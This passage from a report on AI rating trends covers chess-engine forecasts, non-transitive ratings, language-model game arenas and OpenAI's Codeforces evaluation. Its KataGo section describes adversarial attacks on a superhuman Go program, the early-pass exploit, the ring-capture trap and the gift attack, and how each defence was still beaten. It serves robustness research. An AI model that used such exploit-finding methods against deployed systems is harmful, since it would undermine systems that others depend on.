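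These forecasts benefit a little from hindsight, because nobody had reached 2800 in 1979 and a forecaster would also have had to guess the champion's future rating. Deep Thought's 2552 was also an American rating, and if that scale ran 100 points above FIDE's, the last forecast would move from 1996 to 1998. Even so, the trend line would have been more useful than expert opinion at the time. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 conference panel that could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human. In January 1988, a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat any grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

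### The Swedish list as a trend

The SSDF list gives a more regular series. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took the highest rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and looked for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Assuming a linear trend, it found a four-year jump in 2008 but none of ten years or more.

That jump came from both a new program and faster hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that SSDF had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a much faster four-core one just as the new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped when the new Rybka arrived, but by roughly 120 points less. The faster computer therefore accounts for a large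 part of the apparent breakthrough in programming.

Changes in method can produce jumps as well. Grace noticed that all the top engines on one of those other lists fell by about 200 points at the start of 2012, although the previous year's programs were still available. Comparing charts does not always help, because they may share the same data. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) also relies on SSDF ratings, which its compilers took from a Chess.com video for the years up to 2019.

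Dividing an error in the list's overall level by the yearly rise in ratings gives the resulting error in a forecast date. The leading program's rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3238 in 2008, or about 67 points a year. At that rate, SSDF's 100-point correction in 2000 equals about a year and a half of progress. If the correction was right, a forecaster using the uncorrected list would have put the date when machines pass a given human rating about a year and a half too early.

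Stretched rating gaps are a bigger problem for long forecasts. At 67 points a year, a program rated 2000 needs 12 years to reach 2800. Larry Kaufman estimated that games between engines make rating gaps 1.25 times as wide as they would be against people. If he is right, the real gain is about 54 points a year and the program needs 15 years. Stretching causes an error in the slope, which grows with the length of the forecast, whereas an error in the level would shift every predicted date equally.

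The line also stopped fitting the ratings after 2008. At 67 points a year, the leader in 2023 would have had a rating of about 4240, but its actual rating was 3610 because gains had slowed to an average of 25 points a year. AI Impacts was looking for sudden jumps, so its analysis would not flag a gradual slowdown.

### When machines passed people

*AI Impacts' Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess (2020)* dates superhuman play to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list, passing Kasparov's 2851, the highest rating a human had reached. AI Impacts did not use Deep Blue's 1997 win because winning a six-game match does not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The climb from beginner to superhuman level took about 49 years, counting from 1957, when a program by Alex Bernstein first played complete games.

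Both ends of that period are uncertain. AI Impacts could not find a source for Moravec's figure of 800 for the first programs, and another chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. The 2006 date depends on how well SSDF had matched its scale to human ratings. That date also applies to programs on ordinary computers, whereas Deep Blue used 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. A forecaster had to predict when someone would build such a machine and arrange a match, and the rating trend gives no information about either.

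### Forecasts from search depth

Some forecasters tried to predict ratings from what made the programs stronger. A chess program examines possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to a certain depth, then scores the resulting positions. Programmers measure depth in *plies*, where a ply is one move by one side. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, tested the value of depth by playing matches between versions of Belle that differed only in how many plies they searched. Grace reports that an extra ply added around 200 points for ratings between 1400 and 2000, and less above that.

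Hsu and colleagues explain that a typical position has about 38 legal moves, so searching one ply deeper means examining about 38 times as many positions. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this to about six times as many by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. If an extra ply adds 200 rating points and requires six times the speed, each doubling of speed adds about 77 points.

In 1990 Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second, and its builders expected a successor in 1992 to examine about a billion. That is about four successive sixfold increases, worth 800 rating points in total. *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)* (Alliot, 1990) summarised the French edition of the builders' article, which gave the new machine a rating of around 3400. Pierre Nolot, who wrote a commentary for the French magazine, objected that a 3400 player would win almost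 every game against Kasparov, so it made no sense to say the machine might merely threaten him. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the project's leader, replied online that the figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, also looks ahead from 1990 but calculates more cautiously, allowing for Thompson's finding that the gains shrink and assuming only 40 points per doubling above 2500. Better chips and a thousand processors might allow 3.75 billion positions per second within five years, which would give a rating near 3000. The passage includes a warning about the computer scientists who had lost their bets to Levy.

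Deep Blue allows a rough test of the two assumptions. It examined about 200 million positions per second, a little over eight doublings of Deep Thought's speed. At 77 points per doubling it should have reached about 3170, and at 40 points about 2870. If Kasparov's strength was 2800, Deep Blue's 58% score in 1997 gives a performance rating of about 2860. Six games leave a margin of error of more than 100 rating points, but a player rated 3170 should have scored about 5.4 out of 6, and Deep Blue scored 3½. The 40-point assumption was much closer, though partly by luck, because the team had also set out to improve how the machine judged positions.

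The Deep Thought team correctly predicted that a faster successor could beat Kasparov, although their date was five years too early and they expected five times the speed that Deep Blue eventually had. They estimated that the machine would be rated 600 points above him, so they could be far off about its rating and still be right about the winner.

### Why steady gains needed exponential computing

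A program searches one ply deeper each time its speed increases sixfold. If computing speed doubles every two years, a sixfold increase takes a little over five years. At 200 points per ply, the rating rises by about 39 points a year, close to the rates in the table of milestones. The rating trend was linear because computing power was growing exponentially.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured how chess programs' ratings rose with computing power from 1957 to 2019. The programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. Grace points out that repeated doublings of a program's speed look explosive if one counts the positions it examines, but steady if one plots its rating.

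Forecasters also knew that the gain per doubling could shrink. Gillogly (1981), in *Limitations of brute-force programs*, reported that an extra half hour on a two-hour time limit had added 80 points to TECH, a program that played like a weak club player. That is about 250 points per doubling. Gillogly expected the gains to shrink a few rating classes higher. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) puts the usual estimate at 50 points per doubling ten years earlier and closer to 30 by 2014. Chipmakers were by then adding processor cores instead of making each core much faster, and chess programs gained only 60–65% of the benefit from a doubling of cores.

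Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested Stockfish 8 over a wide range of speeds. The program started with a rating of 3302 when searching about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played it against a copy with half the time, then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in all. The first five halvings lowered the rating by 205 points, and the last five lowered it by 1,074. Each version played only the versions next to it in speed, a weakness shared with John Kominek's test with slower copies, so the totals may be well off. But they agree with the other evidence that extra speed matters less once a program already searches many positions. The first halving lowered the rating by only 14 points. At 14 points per doubling, computing speed would have to double nearly five times a year to raise ratings by 67 points a year.

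### How much came from hardware

Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings, and attributed the remaining 12% to other factors such as better algorithms. This probably overstates hardware's contribution. Programmers were improving their methods throughout the same period, and when two causes grow together, a regression that includes only one of them attributes much of the other's effect to it.

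Grace estimated that hardware was responsible for about half of a gain of some 50 points a year, but warned that the evidence was very noisy. Levy and Monty Newborn had argued that between 1978 and 1989 the best ratings rose 200 points for each extra ply of search that hardware made possible. Grace pointed out that this would leave almost nothing for better software to explain. Yet on equal hardware, Rybka gained about 200 points between version 1.1, the best program of 2006, and version 4.1.

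Running old programs on new computers is a more direct test. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first matched the old program Rebel 6 against Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match put no upper limit on the rating gap. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor had become about eight times faster over that period, and giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation raised its rating by 189 points.

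Hardware's share of the progress depends on the source of the total rating gain. Stockfish 13 was 379 points ahead on the CCRL list, so hardware explains half the progress. In the Stockfish team's own tests of new versions against old ones, the gap was 631 points, and hardware explains only 30%. Hippke also found that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, which allows an estimate without ratings. Better software was worth five doublings of speed and better hardware supplied three, so hardware's share was three-eighths, or 38%. All these figures come from games of 30 seconds or less and may differ at slower time limits.

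No fixed split between hardware and software gains applies to the whole history of computer chess, because the value of a faster computer depends on the program running on it. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, while the programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006. A forecast based only on processor speeds could not have included this software lag of roughly a decade, whereas the rating trend reflected improvements in both hardware and software.

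### A curve with a known end

Nobody knows what rating perfect chess would have, so a chess trend cannot show how much room for improvement is left. In the Hex experiments, Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero, so the whole curve was visible. With very little training, the neural networks played no better than at random. Once they began to improve, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points, until the rating levelled off at perfect play. This rate of improvement is about 150 points per doubling, twice the historical figure for chess.

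Jones had wondered whether ratings would leap when a network discovered some key idea, but they rose smoothly. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board required over 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Results from small boards predicted those on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as Jones included more board sizes. Search during play could also replace some training. A network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

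These results are more reliable than most engine ratings, because every network played every other one 1,024 times and the best ones matched a perfect opponent. They support extrapolating a rating trend when the game and the training method stay the same. But the straight part of the curve looks the same whether perfect play is 200 points away or 2,000. Jones could predict where the curve would end only from the pattern on smaller boards, and chess has no comparable series of smaller games with known solutions. Jones also cautioned that the trend might be this smooth only in Hex, which has very simple rules.

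### What a chess rating could not forecast

From about 1980, the rating trend was a good guide to when machines would beat particular classes of human player, up to the champion. Many people hoped to learn something broader from the champion's defeat. Simon and Newell had predicted that machines would win the chess title alongside predictions about theorems and music, and they expected machines to take on every kind of problem people had applied their minds to. The rise in chess ratings contained no information about when their other predictions would come true, because the ratings were based only on chess games.

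Hsu and colleagues also expected computer chess techniques to help with network design, chemical modelling and perhaps the analysis of language. Regan credits computer chess with advances in several areas of computer science, from search methods to the use of many processors at once. A rating could not show which methods would transfer, because a program that used a general search technique could have the same rating as one that relied on a chip that could only generate chess moves.

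Moravec expected machines to begin matching people at more common skills in the following decades. He based this forecast on a comparison of computers' processing power with the brain's, which put Deep Blue at about 3% of human capacity. The chess result was one check on that comparison, but the forecast depended on general-purpose computers becoming more powerful, not on chess ratings continuing to rise. Chess programs have since gained hundreds more rating points, but Stockfish still only plays chess.

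## Non-transitive results in Go and in arenas for language models

A program with a very high rating can lose to a weak player. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is stronger than any human professional. In 2022 researchers trained another program that beat KataGo in nearly every game but loses to people who have only recently learned Go. Since KataGo beats those beginners, the three form a cycle, which no set of ratings can represent. The ratings of language models may hide smaller cycles.

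### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The version they attacked had learned from about 57 million games against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their attacker only in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it became good at beating KataGo rather than at Go in general. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its internal workings. The attacker started as a random network that would have lost every game to the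 full KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger versions with more search whenever it was winning often enough.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The researchers' first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer games. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

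The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A player with a few months' experience might see how to save the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such networks misjudge ring-shaped groups, which are rare in normal games.

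| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout. Wang and colleagues estimated that with more than about 128 visits, KataGo is stronger than any human, while 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates have margins of error of more than 10 percentage points. Even so, extra search clearly helps KataGo, but it does not make it safe from the attack.

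The attacker is a very poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS, it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trap from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

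Other programs have the same weakness. The attacker, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best humans almost never beat. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero without computer assistance.

### Why no set of ratings fits

A 97.3% score implies that the attacker should be rated 623 points above KataGo. Wang and colleagues put KataGo, using 512 visits, more than 600 points above the best human, who is in turn far above a 17-kyu player. Even if that second gap were only 600 points, which is surely too low, the attacker should be rated 1,200 points below KataGo. Changing any of the three ratings to fit one result makes another prediction worse.

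KataGo, an amateur and the attacker have no clear order, unlike the players in the first section's examples of ratings that failed to add up. If the three played each other equally often, each would win nearly all its games against one opponent and lose nearly all against the other. A Bradley–Terry fit would give them about the same rating and predict three even matches, although all three would be one-sided.

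Rating lists normally avoid this problem because nobody enters a program built to beat one particular competitor. KataGo's high rating is a fair summary of its results against the programs it has played. If the attacker joined the list, KataGo's rating would fall by an amount that depended on how often the two played each other.

Wang and colleagues had to assume that ratings were transitive to estimate KataGo's strength. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, and assumed it would win at least 90% of games against the best human. They then linked it to KataGo through games between programs, and used KataGo's self-play results to estimate how much extra search improves its play. The 90% figure is doubtful because a 20–0 record only supports a win rate of at least about 83% at the usual confidence level. The search estimate is also doubtful,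 since ratings based on self-play can be far off, as the chess section showed.

A July 2026 match offered a more direct comparison. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. It was a quiet contest over territory, so Shin doesn't seem to have used the ring trap. The handicap gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start, yet KataGo won one of the three games, which is consistent with KataGo being stronger on equal terms. We can't calculate the rating gap from this result because the rating formula has no term for a handicap.

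### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trap was under way. By May 2023 the attacker could not win any of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

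In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. In the second defence, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defence. The table gives results at 65,536 visits, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

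| Version attacked | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Each defence failed at a level of search far beyond what KataGo needs to beat professionals, but these figures do not rank the defences because the attackers had different amounts of training. Most of the attacks were variations on the ring trap. Wu pointed out in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board* that even the attack on the vision transformer was one of these. One attack, the "gift attack", was new. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. KataGo lost 91% of these games at 512 visits, though the attack worked less well when it searched more.

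The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, with less than 5% as much training as the version that had gone through nine rounds, beat that version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

The nine rounds also show how ratings could give a false impression of progress. In each round, the new KataGo and the new attacker usually beat all of the other side's earlier versions, so both would appear to improve steadily if they were rated only on those games. The final KataGo still lost 42% of its games to the final attacker, which used a strategy that any human amateur can defend against.

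Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may seldom explore unusual positions. KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, but the team's experiment gives little reason to expect this to solve the problem. The latest network they tested was from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the 2026 versions could withstand a newly trained attacker.

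### Where cycles are common

The researchers had to search deliberately for KataGo's weakness, but cycles may also arise among players who are only trying to win. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proposes that many games have a structure shaped like a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents how many cycles there are among players of similar strength. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends. Middling players can have many combinations of strengths and weaknesses, but few ways of playing well remain as play approaches perfection.

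Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in all nine games they tested. They used artificial players, which in most cases they created by varying how far a standard search program looked ahead. This gave an even spread of ability, but the players may have been less varied than people.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same pattern in human games. They collected more than a billion game records from Lichess and another chess site, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month since 2013. They used the results to build a table of how players at different rating levels scored against each other. They then measured non-transitivity by counting the three-way cycles in the table, and by sorting the table into tiers whose members could not be put in order. Larger tiers meant more non-transitivity.

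Both measures were highest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where Lichess players were most common, and fell towards either end of the rating range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with non-transitivity strongest between 40% and 60% of the way up the rating range.

The human data are better evidence for the general shape than for any particular number of cycles. Sanjaya and colleagues kept only the result of each game and the two players' ratings, so their cycles are between groups of players, not individuals with distinct styles. Some cycles may also be due to chance, because groups with similar ratings score close to 50% against each other, and a few lucky games can change which group appears stronger. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles make it harder for players to climb out of the middle range, but players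 could be crowded there for other reasons.

If the account is right, a rating list orders the strongest players more reliably than those in the middle. As an AI system improves from beginner to expert, the middle of its trend line would also be the least certain part, because its rating there would depend most on which opponents it meets.

KataGo is an awkward case for this reassuring view of top ratings. Wang and colleagues note that, on the spinning-top account, comparisons involving such a strong program should be mostly transitive. But the account concerns players of similar strength, and KataGo's attacker is near the bottom of the scale. A narrow top means that the leading programs rarely form cycles with one another, but it does not rule out a weak opponent that has learned to exploit one of them.

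### How copies of a competitor distort ratings

Cycles do more damage when a pool contains several near-identical competitors. Suppose A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A. Each has the same total, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating. Now add copies of C that score 50% against one another, and let everyone play everyone else equally often:

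| Number of Cs in the pool | A's rating minus B's | Predicted score for A against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −88 | 38% |
| 5 | −209 | 23% |
| 10 | −281 | 17% |
| Very many | −382 | 10% |

A's true score against B is 75% in every row. With ten Cs in the pool, A scores 0.75 against B but only 0.25 against each C, for a total of 3.25 out of 11. B scores 0.25 against A and 0.75 against each C, for a total of 7.75. The fit has to reproduce these totals, so it rates B far above A, although neither has changed.

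Adding copies of C mainly raises the rating of B, which is good at beating C. With ten copies in the pool, C is rated 140 points above A and 140 below B. A company that enters many versions of its model may therefore raise a competitor's rating instead of its own.

Copies of an agent can also distort ratings when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A scores 55% against B, B scores 52% against C, and A scores 90% against C. With one B in the pool, the fitted ratings predict that A will score about 78% against C. With ten Bs, the prediction falls to 63% because the close results involving the Bs outweigh the single lopsided pairing.

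Pools of language models are likely to contain such siblings. Developers often release a model in several sizes, with updated versions and different settings for how long it reasons. Models that share training data and methods probably share some strengths and weaknesses. Even if they are not exact copies, they can distort the ratings if they get similar results against the same opponents. The size of the distortion depends on how far the real results depart from a simple ranking, which cannot be determined from the ratings alone.

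### Language models in Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle Game Arena is a public platform where language models play games against one another, and its leaderboard converts the results into Elo ratings. Google DeepMind launched it in 2025 with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions. Chess was the first game. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest ratings in February 2026.

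Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, presents the newer models' large lead over the Gemini 2.5 models as a sign of rapid progress. The lead is good evidence that the newer models would usually beat the older ones at chess under the arena's conditions. But the size of the lead depends on which models are in the pool, and several of them are related Gemini models.

In 2026 the arena added poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, the players talk in ordinary language while a team of villagers tries to identify the werewolves hidden among them, who lie to avoid detection. Elo's formula fits this game poorly because a model's record depends on its teammates, and because a model that lies well may be bad at spotting other models' lies. The January 2026 leaderboard gives each model an "equilibrium rating" instead of an Elo rating, and also lists its average cost per game.

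### How an equilibrium rating works

An equilibrium rating replaces the actual mix of opponents in the pool with a calculated one. The idea comes from game theory. Lanctot and colleagues describe one such method, Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018. For contests between two competitors, it has four steps:

1. Measure how often each competitor beats each of the others, and put the results in a table.
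2. Imagine a game in which two people each secretly choose a competitor from the table to play on their behalf.
3. Find the mix of choices that no other choice can beat on average. This is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its choices most evenly.
4. Rate each competitor by its average score against that mix.

In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium mix is one-third of each, and all three score 50% against it. Adding nine copies of C doesn't change these scores, because the ten Cs together make up one-third of the mix, so the false 281-point gap between A and B disappears. Werewolf needs a more complicated table to account for teams and roles, but the purpose is still to keep a model's rating from depending on how many similar models are in the pool.

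The resulting number is harder to interpret than an Elo rating. Suppose, for simplicity, that KataGo always beats humans, humans always beat the attacker, and the attacker always beats KataGo. With one amateur in the pool, the equilibrium mix is again one-third of each, so KataGo and the amateur have the same rating. If a professional who always beats the amateur joins the pool, the professional takes the amateur's place in the mix and gets the same rating as KataGo, despite losing every game to it. The amateur's rating falls from 50% to 33%. Lanctot and colleagues list this sensitivity to the choice of competitors as one of the method's drawbacks.

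Nash averaging also ignores much of the data. If one model beats all the others, the equilibrium mix consists only of that model, and every other model's rating is its score against it. Two weaker models that each lose 99% of their games against the leader get the same rating, even if one of them always beats the other.

Equilibrium ratings are also hard to use for tracking progress, because the best competitor always scores exactly 50% against the equilibrium mix. If each year's leading model beats the previous year's, the leader's rating will still be 50% every year, and older models' ratings will fall whenever a better one arrives. Unlike an Elo gap, a difference between two equilibrium ratings does not predict how the two competitors will score against each other, so a trend line through these ratings would not measure improvement.

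Lanctot and colleagues prefer a related method from voting theory called maximal lotteries. It treats each game or task as a voter and considers only which competitor did better, not by how much. Their version sorts competitors into tiers by repeatedly finding the group of winners and removing it. Members of a cycle end up in the same tier, and adding copies of a competitor does not change the result. The voting approach also predicted outcomes in a complex seven-player game better than Elo did. This makes it a good way to rank a current set of models, but the tiers don't measure how far apart the models are.

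### More numbers, or the whole table

One number per player may be too few to describe the results. Hamilton and colleagues explain that any full set of results, once converted into rating gaps, can be split in exactly one way into a part that fits a ranking and a part that consists of cycles. Ordinary ratings discard the cyclic part, however large it is. With three players, the ranking needs two numbers (the third player's rating can be set to zero) and the cycles need one. With 50 players, the ranking needs 49 numbers and the cycles can need as many as 1,176.

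Some systems therefore give each player extra numbers to describe the cycles. One of these, Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo, can represent the cycle of A, B and C correctly. It predicts winners better than ordinary Elo, but copies of a player can still distort it, as Lanctot and colleagues point out. The extra numbers also have no obvious meaning and are hard to show on a trend line. They are most useful as a warning that the single rating is leaving out something important, which is the case if they improve the predictions a lot.

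Publishing the full table of results is simpler. Anyone can then look for cycles, combine siblings into one entry or calculate whichever rating they prefer, which a chart of ratings alone does not allow. The disadvantage is that a full table requires many games. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so 100 games per pair would mean 122,500 games. Chess engines can play that many with little compute at fast time limits, but language models that reason at length before every move would need a lot. A full table also covers only the opponents that somebody entered, so a table of ordinary Go programs would not have included the program that attacked KataGo. This limit matters for safety tests as well.

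### Fixed opponents in StarSkirmish Bench

The most direct remedy when comparing models over time is to keep some of the opponents the same. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) tests how well language models can write programs, or bots, that play the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Each model has one hour to write a bot. It can play practice games and read reports on them to find out what went wrong.

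In the September 2026 version, ten models wrote five bots each. These 50 bots joined nine strong bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. Each of the 62 entrants played every other entrant six times, twice on each of three maps, for a total of 11,346 games. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games at once, averaged the ratings of each model's five bots, and converted that average into the model's expected score against the 12 bots not written by language models. On the final scale, the weakest demonstration bot scores 0 and Stardust, the best human-written bot, scores 100. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first place.

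This scale is easier to interpret than a rating within a pool of language models because the human-written bots are the same for every model. If they stay in the test, a score of 60 next year can still be measured relative to them. Averaging over five bots also reduces the effect of one lucky or unlucky hour of programming.

However, the score also depends on opponents that are not fixed. Each model-written bot played 72 games against the 12 reference bots and 294 against other bots written by language models, including four by the same model. The score comes from a rating fitted to all 366 games, so it can change when new models join, even if no result against a reference bot changes. This could matter in StarCraft, because results from its sequel, StarCraft II, fitted a clear ranking less well than chess results did in Bertrand and colleagues' tests. A model's five bots played 360 games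 in total against the reference bots. If differences between the five bots are ignored, that is enough for a standard error of less than 3 percentage points, so McPheeters could report the actual score against the reference bots alongside the predicted one.

Fixed opponents also stop being informative once a model beats them nearly every time. McPheeters would then have to add stronger bots and run enough games between the old and new bots to put both sets on the same rating scale.

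A model can also learn to beat particular opponents without becoming better at the game. The models in StarSkirmish practise against the demonstration bots and Stardust, whose results help determine the models' scores, and against other human-written bots. An hour of practice is far less than the attack on KataGo required, which would have taken about six years of training on a single graphics processor, and a bot that beats a dozen varied opponents probably plays reasonably well. But in both cases the training is against opponents that cannot adapt. Keeping a few reference bots out of the practice games would show how much of a model's score depends on having met its opponents before.

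## How OpenAI calculated a Codeforces rating for o3

The programming contest website Codeforces has many thousands of active users with ratings from earlier rounds, which gives AI developers a large pool of human opponents. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had reached a rating of 2727 there. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) gave a figure of 2724 and explained the calculation. AI has since gone well past that level, as the title of The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* indicates. The o3 rating is still a useful case because OpenAI published the result for every problem, so we can check what went into it.

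### How a contest produces a rating

Contestants in a Codeforces round typically have two or three hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. To be accepted, a program must give the right output on a series of hidden tests, within limits on running time and memory. Division 1 rounds are for contestants with high ratings, lower divisions have easier problems, and some rounds combine Divisions 1 and 2.

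Speed affects the score. In a guide to the rules, the Codeforces user djm03178 gives the formula for Division 1, Division 2 and combined rounds. Suppose a problem is worth x points at the start of a contest lasting d minutes. A contestant who solves it in minute t, after w wrong submissions, earns

max(0.3x, x − 120xt/(250d) − 50w)

with the time deduction rounded down to a whole number. In a two-hour contest, a 1,000-point problem loses 4 points a minute. Someone who solves it after 10 minutes and two wrong submissions earns 860 points, and someone who solves it at the last moment, with no mistakes, earns about 520. During the contest, people see only whether their program passes the *pretests*, which are a subset of the tests. Codeforces runs the full set afterwards, and a program that fails then earns nothing.

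The scores determine the finishing order, and only the order affects ratings. In *Open Codeforces Rating System* (Mirzayanov, 2015), the site's founder explains that Codeforces applies Elo's formula to every pair of contestants, treating whoever finishes higher as the winner. Adding up the probabilities gives a contestant's expected place:

expected place = 1 + the sum, over all other contestants i, of 1 / (1 + 10^((R − R_i)/400))

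Each term is the probability that contestant i, rated R_i, finishes ahead of the contestant rated R. Before one round, the expected place was about 1.7 for the user tourist, rated 3503, and about 10.7 for Petr, rated 3029.

A performance rating is the R at which a contestant's expected place equals their actual place. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes finding it by trial and error, raising the guess if the expected place is worse than the actual one and lowering it if it is better. For example, someone who finishes second against three opponents rated 2400, 2700 and 3000 has a performance rating of about 2875. For third place it would be about 2525. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, one place usually makes much less difference.

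A person's official rating moves only part of the way towards the performance rating. Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the person's expected and actual places, finds the rating at which someone would be expected to finish there, and moves the person's rating halfway to it. Someone expected to come 100th who comes 25th moves halfway to the rating of a typical 50th-place finisher. Codeforces then adjusts everyone's changes slightly to prevent rating inflation. None of this applied to o3, whose 2724 is a performance rating for a group of contests.

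Codeforces also rates problems on the same scale as contestants. A contestant whose rating equals a problem's rating has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest, according to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a programming benchmark.

### Twelve simulated contests

OpenAI tested o3 on 12 past contests rather than in live rounds. The contests took place between December 2023 and August 2024, after o3's training data ended, and OpenAI also searched for signs that the model had seen the problems in training. OpenAI calls these Division 1 contests, but only four were for Division 1 alone. The other eight opened with easy problems rated 800 or 900. OpenAI left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade.

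For each contest, OpenAI followed these steps:

1. It had o3 write 1,162 programs for each problem. A learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI submitted up to ten.
2. It ran the submissions against the full set of tests and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed.
3. For each solved problem, it gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts.
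4. It added up these scores and found o3's place in the contest's actual standings.

OpenAI then looked for the rating that made o3's places in all 12 contests most likely, given the human contestants' ratings. This is a Bradley–Terry fit with everyone else's rating held fixed. OpenAI averaged across the contests so that those with more entrants would not count for more. The method recovered the known ratings of human contestants when OpenAI tested it on them. The formula printed in the paper lacks the "1 +" in the denominator, which must be a misprint because the formula would then produce probabilities above 1.

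The submission rules for o3 differed slightly from those for people. A person whose program passes the pretests but fails the full tests gets no second chance, whereas o3 could move on to its next program. This probably made little difference, because OpenAI notes that pretests in Division 1 are usually strong, and o3 solved most of its problems with the first submission. People also have an advantage, since they can use a failed submission to correct their program, while o3's ten submissions were independent.

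### Which problems o3 solved

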